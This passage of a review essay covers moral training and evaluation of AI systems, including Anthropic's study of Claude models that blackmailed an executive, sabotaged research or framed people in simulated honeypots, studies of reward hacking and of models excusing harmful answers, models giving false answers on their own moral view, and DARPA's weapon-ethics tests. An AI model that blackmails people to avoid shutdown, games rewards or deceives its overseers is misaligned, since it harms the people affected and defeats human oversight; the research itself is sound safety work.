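| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cooperating always raises the utilitarian reward by 2, so an agent trained on that reward should cooperate even with a player who exploits it in every round. Tennant and colleagues also used a deontological reward, which depends on whether an action breaks a rule. The agent receives a penalty if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise, so it can defect without penalty against a player who has just defected.

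The training produced the intended kinds of play and could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other two-player games. *MoralReason* argues that real generalisation is hard to establish because the training was long and the new games were similar to the old one. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

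Developers can also calculate the right moves and train a model to copy them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with GPT-4o for two kinds of player, one purely selfish and one that also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* applied such models to self-driving dilemmas and price setting. It reports that the training also improved results on standard safety tests, including bias tests, with little change in factual accuracy.

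*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to settings that differed more from the training. Its training games contained only numbers and no moral language, yet training on them reduced a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by up to 35%. Only public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, had this effect. Two-player games of reciprocity, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not. The game's complexity also had to suit the model.

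### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of moral training outside games. It covers why the Claude 4 models had blackmailed an executive in the company's simulated workplace, and what kind of training would prevent it.

The researchers considered whether earlier training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When acting as an agent with an email account, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI systems. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved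 fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The team measured misconduct as the average rate across three honeypot scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

To train the model on situations similar to the test, the team had Claude write scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A language model then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not take the unethical option. These came to about 30 million tokens (words and word fragments). Training on them reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a near-copy of the test.

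The team then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how the agent explained itself by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the responses. In the most effective version, they told it to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model learned only from the responses. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

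Two of the published examples show the difference. Without the extra instructions, an agent that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its answer on the rival's poor safety record and its own goals. With the instructions, an agent that could falsify performance data calls the comparison it faces unfair, then lists its obligations and decides to object through proper channels.

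Both agents behave correctly, so a filter that checks only the action would keep both examples. The team repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and found similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The explanations were part of the visible answers, because these datasets did not include the private reasoning that some models write before answering.

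### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the team's most efficient training set, the model gave advice on a user's dilemma and never faced one itself. In these dilemmas, breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would usually help achieve a reasonable goal.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than people can approve a response. The model declines to pick a new limit and asks what caused an earlier automatic response to cut power to 47,000 customers. It also suggests speeding up approval and letting software act alone only when the effects are small and reversible.

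Claude wrote these conversations with the help of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company's models should think and behave. For each conversation, Claude drafted a dilemma from one part of the constitution, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The table shows the average misconduct of Claude Sonnet 4 on the three honeypots after each kind of training:

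| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, selected for refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the dilemmas | – | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | – | 19% |

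Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. But without the rewritten answers, it worked barely better than no added training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the quality of the answers, and using conversations that differ from the test was not enough on its own.

The model's explanations in the blackmail scenario also changed. Before this training, models that chose blackmail often wrote that their goal justified it. In a published example from after the training, the model considered five options, including blackmail and telling management about the affair. It rejected those two and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision, even though the shutdown conflicted with its assigned goal.

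### Good test scores and poor generalisation

Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct in held-out audits, which put the model in many other kinds of situations. In an older version of these audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-copies.

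The same could happen with the refund agent. Suppose its developers train it on 10,000 scenarios in which it could falsely tick the box for identity checks. It may learn never to do that and score perfectly on the false-tick test, but still mislead customers about their refunds. The developers would then have lost a warning sign while most of the problem remained. If they had trained it on advice about honesty instead, the false-tick test would still be held out from training, and a good score would be much better evidence that the agent is honest.

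Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in many other ways.

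### Principles and stories

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues started with a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. They trained it on invented documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, that discuss the constitution or describe AI systems that follow it. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave it a small amount of general training on conversations.

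After training on a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from the blackmail tests alone, so it isn't comparable to the earlier 22%, which averages three tests on a finished model. The rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens, so a larger set might have reduced it further.

Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A story can show what a character does and explain why. The team gave the characters signs of good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether the psychological details mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

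Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to do better in the blackmail test, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The team also tested whether later training would erase the improvement. They gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, and the versions first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout.

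The team also found that safety training worked better when some tasks listed tools the model could use, even though the tools didn't help with the request. This fits their explanation that the original safety training had been too narrow.

Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with these methods, scored 0% in the blackmail scenario and related tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a finite set of tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and later simulations support the warning. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was the model that coached the whistleblower in the scenario described earlier. A single company ran the experiments, mostly on its small and medium-sized models. The researchers do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

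### Results with other models

Some experiments on other models suggest the same. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a study from two American universities, trained models on constitution-based responses in only two areas, harassment and illegal activity. The models also became safer in areas excluded from the training data. The size of the effect depended on the ethical outlook the constitution expressed.

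*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on artificial records of agents using tools, which made it leak confidential information more often in tests. Removing the records that contained harmful actions did not meaningfully reduce the leaks. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every model, so the study provides little evidence about it. Selecting refusals had a similarly weak effect in the study described above, so choosing examples by the agent's actions was not enough in either case.

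Training on documents can also fail. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped that if the model later learned to cheat on coding tasks, it would not become dishonest or harmful in other ways. The model learned to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

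Telling the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable there did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association in a model but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. This does not fully explain the difference from Anthropic's results, since Anthropic's stories also had to counter an existing image of AI from science fiction. The later training may matter more, because Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour while Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of this kind of early training often did not last through further training.

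In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when a model is taught rules and later training directly rewards breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short constitution using documents, examples and reinforcement learning, and it generally followed the rules afterwards. They then rewarded it either for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems or for cheating on coding tasks.

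The earlier training slowed the first kind of misbehaviour but did not prevent it, and the model also learned to cheat on the coding tasks. It made little difference which of three versions of the constitution the team used. One gave no reasons for its rules, one said the rules applied because they were in the constitution, and one derived them from American interests.

This result is weak evidence against teaching reasons, because America's lead in AI is an odd reason for refusing to help someone hurt people. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a different result from Li and colleagues, who studied a method called Model Spec Midtraining. Explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

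The models that Khursheed and colleagues had taught a constitution were especially prone to such excuses after training that rewarded harmful answers. Before nearly all of those answers, they argued that their rules did not cover the request, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, often gave no justification.

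## Does better behaviour in such tests amount to ethical judgement?

The models that excused themselves after training on a constitution could still discuss their rules fluently while breaking them, so a good moral argument is not proof of good judgement. Neither is a good test score, because a model can reach the right answer by copying. Whether better behaviour amounts to ethical judgement depends on what judgement requires, and there are at least four candidates:

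| Possible requirement | Example for the refund agent | Can a simulation test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable conduct | It almost never misleads a customer | Yes, for situations like those simulated |
| Sensitivity to what matters in new cases | It notices that a customer who wants the money sent elsewhere may be under threat | Yes, if the cases differ enough from the training data |
| Reasons that guide action | It tells the truth because the customer will rely on it, not because it suspects a test | Partly, by changing the facts behind the reason |
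| Experience and accountability | It can regret a wrong decision and answer for it | No |

A simulation can't test the last requirement because it shows only how a system behaves, and a system that felt nothing could behave the same way. Accountability also depends on arrangements outside the simulator, such as who has to compensate a customer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it.

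In *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023) distinguish a "moral machine", which applies moral norms, from an "ethical machine", which would also have to be able to revise its norms, understand the alternatives, weigh the case for changing them and justify its conclusion. Developers may not want all of these abilities, because a system could come closer to ethical judgement in this sense and become less safe. The Claude models that mislabelled transcripts, for example, acted on their own moral view against their instructions and gave false answers.

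### Three views of artificial moral agents

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen point out that machines already make decisions with moral consequences, often with nobody watching. They treat moral agency as a matter of degree, depending on how independently a system acts and how sensitive it is to morally relevant facts. A car that cannot exceed a set speed has only "operational morality", since its designers made every moral choice in advance. A system that can itself assess some morally important aspects of a situation has "functional morality", whether or not it is conscious. They argue that engineers can and should build systems with functional morality without waiting for philosophers to settle what consciousness is.

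The best reply to Wallach and Allen is that ethical sensitivity in tests may not be the same ability as ethical sensitivity elsewhere. Systems can acquire it from general principles, from many cases or from both, and Schicktanz and colleagues note that learning from cases might teach a system mainly to avoid punishment. Wallach and Allen can answer that this is a reason for better tests. They would find it harder to say who is responsible when an only partly sensitive system does harm, because a person is either answerable for the decision or not.

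Swoboda and Lauwaert argue for a more specific claim, that artificial agents can embody moral values. They are replying to the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who holds that technology is neutral because only beings that make decisions can have values. Their argument has three steps:

1. To hold a value is to prefer some states of affairs to others and to be moved to act on that preference.
2. An artificial agent can contain a model of morality that ranks its options and determines which one it takes.
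3. If this design makes it likely that the results will accord with a value, the agent embodies that value.

A cash machine that shows the correct balance gives honest output, but it does not qualify because it has no representation of honesty. Swoboda and Lauwaert use the text-game results described in the previous section as evidence that some agents do qualify.

Pitt's defenders could object to the first step, since a chess program ranks moves without endorsing victory. But even if the argument succeeds, it shows little about judgement. The driving planner with a formula for sharing risk also ranks its options by a moral standard, and it would apply the formula the same way if someone had typed in the wrong weights. Swoboda and Lauwaert accept part of this limit and do not claim that such agents are the moral equals of humans. Their standard also counts against one of their own examples,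 an agent that did not embody honesty because its artificial conscience made it more deceptive.

Robert Sparrow rejects the project of building ethics into machines in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Someone deciding whether to move a dying parent into a care home can't settle the matter by adopting a stranger's answer, however well the stranger reasons. Sparrow also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, advice about forgiveness carries more weight from someone who has been wronged. He concludes that a machine, which has no such life, can produce only a shallow imitation of ethics.

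This argument is persuasive for advice on how to live, but much less so for the decisions in most simulations. How much room to leave a cyclist, or whether to tell a customer that a claim has failed, should not depend on the personal history of whoever decides. Professions and regulators write rules for such cases so that everyone in the role will act the same way. Sparrow could reply that the people who wrote the rules made the moral judgements and the machine only applies them. That may be right, but applying rules in situations their writers did not foresee takes something that at least resembles judgement, and testers can measure whether a system does it well.

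### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving those answers on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate).

A system that performs well in tests without being competent may fail when the situation changes. For example, a hospital's system might rank transplant patients correctly in every test only because the test files always listed the most urgent patient first. In real use, where the order is random, it would often choose the wrong patients.

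Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring competence. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce an answer from its training data, which includes the well-known dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026) that testers therefore need questions the models have not seen, written so that models cannot pass by guessing what people want to hear. The paper gives an unusual artificial insemination case in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that objects to incest in this case may be responding to a familiar pattern of family relations instead of the facts.

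The second obstacle is that morality depends on many interacting considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week doesn't affect whether the lie is wrong. The third is that acceptable answers vary between cultures, and a single model can produce arguments from several incompatible moral outlooks without consistently following any of them.

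Existing tests of ethical judgement are often too easy. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise scenarios in which the moral features are already pointed out and tests that score only the verdict. They instead assess whether a model can identify the relevant features, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when information is missing. The six models they studied generally did better than people without training in ethics on ordinary test cases, but several did significantly worse than such people when the team hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

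The models in that experiment are now old. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models can now perceive the moral features of a situation and are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. This is plausible for problems that a user types into a chat window. Skill at those problems is weaker evidence about agents, which have to notice a moral problem in the middle of another task without being asked.

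### A worked test

Testers can check for competence by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent about a $200 order on the account she shares with her husband. He paid with his own card and left a note on the order: "Please don't tell my wife. It's for her birthday." The agent should keep the gift a surprise without lying, perhaps by suggesting that she ask him.

| Version | What changes | Answer that fits the facts |
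|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Keep the surprise |
| Relevant change | He used her personal card without asking | Tell her who made the charge |
| Irrelevant change | He ordered on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Keep the surprise |
| Alarming words | The note adds "she'll kill me if she finds out" | Keep the surprise |
| Missing fact | The record does not show whose card paid | Find out before answering |

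An agent that always keeps secrets gets three of the five right, so testers should score the set as a whole. An agent's responses suggest judgement if it changes its answer when the card changes, keeps the same answer when only the day or the idiom changes, and asks a question when the important fact is missing. The second version still has the word "birthday" in the note, so an agent that has only learned to associate birthdays with harmless secrets will fail.

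A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so testers need to run each version many times. If the agent tells the wife in 2 of 50 runs of the original, 3 of 50 with the Tuesday order and 47 of 50 with her card, the difference between 2 and 3 could easily be chance, but the difference between 2 and 47 could not. Testers should also vary the format. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply.

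The same method can partly test whether an agent's reasons guide its actions. If the agent explains that it kept the secret because the husband paid with his own card, changing the card should change its decision. If it keeps the secret anyway, the card was not its real reason. A correct change in its decision is weaker evidence, since the agent may have reacted to something else in the altered record, such as an extra payment warning. Tests that grade written reasoning, such as *MOREBENCH* (2025), also need this kind of check, because a model can write good reasons that play no part in its choice.

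Someone still has to decide which details are relevant, and using a language model for this is circular if its moral sensitivity is also in doubt. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks only whether a model picks out the same moral features when testers make changes that should not matter, across different kinds of moral concern and social setting, so no one has to grade each answer as right or wrong. This works on a large scale, but an agent that always keeps secrets would also look stable, so testers also need to make changes that should matter.

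### Whose judgement is it?

Almost everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant, but people disagree about whether many other details matter. "The Moral Machine experiment" (Awad et al., *Nature*, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car that could not stop, and they chose whom it should kill. The people in the pictures varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally.

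Most participants preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences differed between countries, which the researchers grouped into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and China, than in a "Southern" one that included much of Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

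A car trained on the world average would therefore match the views of few countries. Training it on each country's average would raise a different problem, because a popular preference can still be unjust. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age. The participants were also volunteers, disproportionately young men.

Critics object more fundamentally to the form of the questions. Schicktanz and colleagues cite work criticising such dilemmas as too narrow or abstract to guide the design of automated vehicles. Participants know exactly who will die, while a real car must act on a blurred shape ahead and several uncertain predictions. Most of the ethics of driving also concerns routine duties, such as slowing down beside parked vehicles in case someone steps out. Participants were forced to choose a victim, but when Bigman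 and Gray let people choose to treat everyone equally, in a 2020 reply in *Nature*, most did.

Defenders of the dilemmas can answer that ordinary driving also shifts risk from one person to another, as the example of passing a cyclist showed, and that extreme cases reveal priorities that are hard to see when the risks are small. This supports using the dilemmas to study public opinion. But forced choices are less suited to training or testing an AI system, because in many real cases the best action is to stop, ask or hand the decision to someone else, and they leave that option out. A good test should allow it, but should also include cases where the agent already knows enough to decide, because an agent that refers every decision to a manager isn't exercising judgement either.

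Simulation can also inform human judgement instead of replacing it. Schicktanz and colleagues propose simulating people with dementia, their carers and the devices that monitor them, with different priorities such as privacy or safety, so that designers can see the trade-offs before they build anything. People then decide which trade-off is acceptable.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In January 2024, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces, announced a 24-month programme called ASIMOV. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), requires contractors to break down five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into measurable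 behaviour, then test existing algorithms in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. A government team checks how many kinds of scenario each benchmark covers and how much its scores change when a scenario is altered slightly.

DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme, to recipients including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. The programme does not develop weapons or the algorithms that control them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

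The standard in these tests is "military operational values", which include following the commander's intent. A weapon could therefore score perfectly while taking part in an unjust war. A philosopher whose team had unsuccessfully applied for a contract told The New Republic that paying RTX (formerly Raytheon), which will make such weapons, to work out their ethics sounded like a satirical headline, though DARPA has a separate group to advise on ethics and law. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, doubts that practice in simulation can produce ethics at all. He thinks people form moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them, and that this is unlike playing billions of games of chess.

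Few results have appeared so far. One paper from a team that includes Lockheed Martin staff describes a method without test results. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a two-part score. A number shows compliance with the laws of war, where 0 is illegal and 1 is the legal minimum. Letters show abilities beyond that, such as actively trying to reduce civilian deaths rather than just keeping them within legal limits. Keeping the parts separate makes it harder for a high ethical score to hide an illegal act.

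A study from the University of New South Wales shows how much can depend on combining scores. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, asked in which of two invented scenarios it would be better to use an autonomous weapon. They scored each for force protection (roughly, the military advantage of attacking) and for proportionality (avoiding excessive force). The first scenario averaged 15 and 4, the second 8 and 10. Three automatic methods then set the weights:

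| Weights based on | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within each attribute | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between the attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The first scenario wins whenever force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight, so the choice of method decides the answer. Akay and colleagues take the second row as a sign that human judgement matters. But the 0.93 arose because the expert's estimate of how proportionality would vary between the scenarios was further from the simulated data than the estimate for force protection. It is a measure of surprise, not of how important the expert considered proportionality, yet it is used in place of a moral decision about priorities.

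*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far, by a DARPA-funded team led by the software company Kitware. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but its institutions largely match those of the ASIMOV team that Kitware (2024) announced. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. They divided the five principles into 135 measurable items and ran 215 versions of the mission, varying how well hidden the targets were and how many civilians were nearby.

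The drone recognised civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier versions. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. A test of recognition or mission success alone would have missed the problem.

The difficulty scale is less convincing as a measure of ethics. In the paper's worked example, the difficulty of recognising vehicles depends on rain, fog, time of day and altitude, which make vehicles harder to see without making it harder to know what is right. DARPA had said in its call that it aimed to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects.

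The scoring can also mislead. A run's score is the difficulty of the easiest item the drone passed. In one example, a drone that passes items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest item but passes the other two, its score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 67%. Anyone who reads only the score would think the drone had improved.

The drone failed because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for acting on a target concern how certain the identification is, not who is standing next to the target. An engineer could probably raise the score with one line of code that forbids marking a target within a set distance of a civilian. That would make the drone safer, but it would not help the drone recognise other dangers to civilians, such as a target beside a dam above a village.
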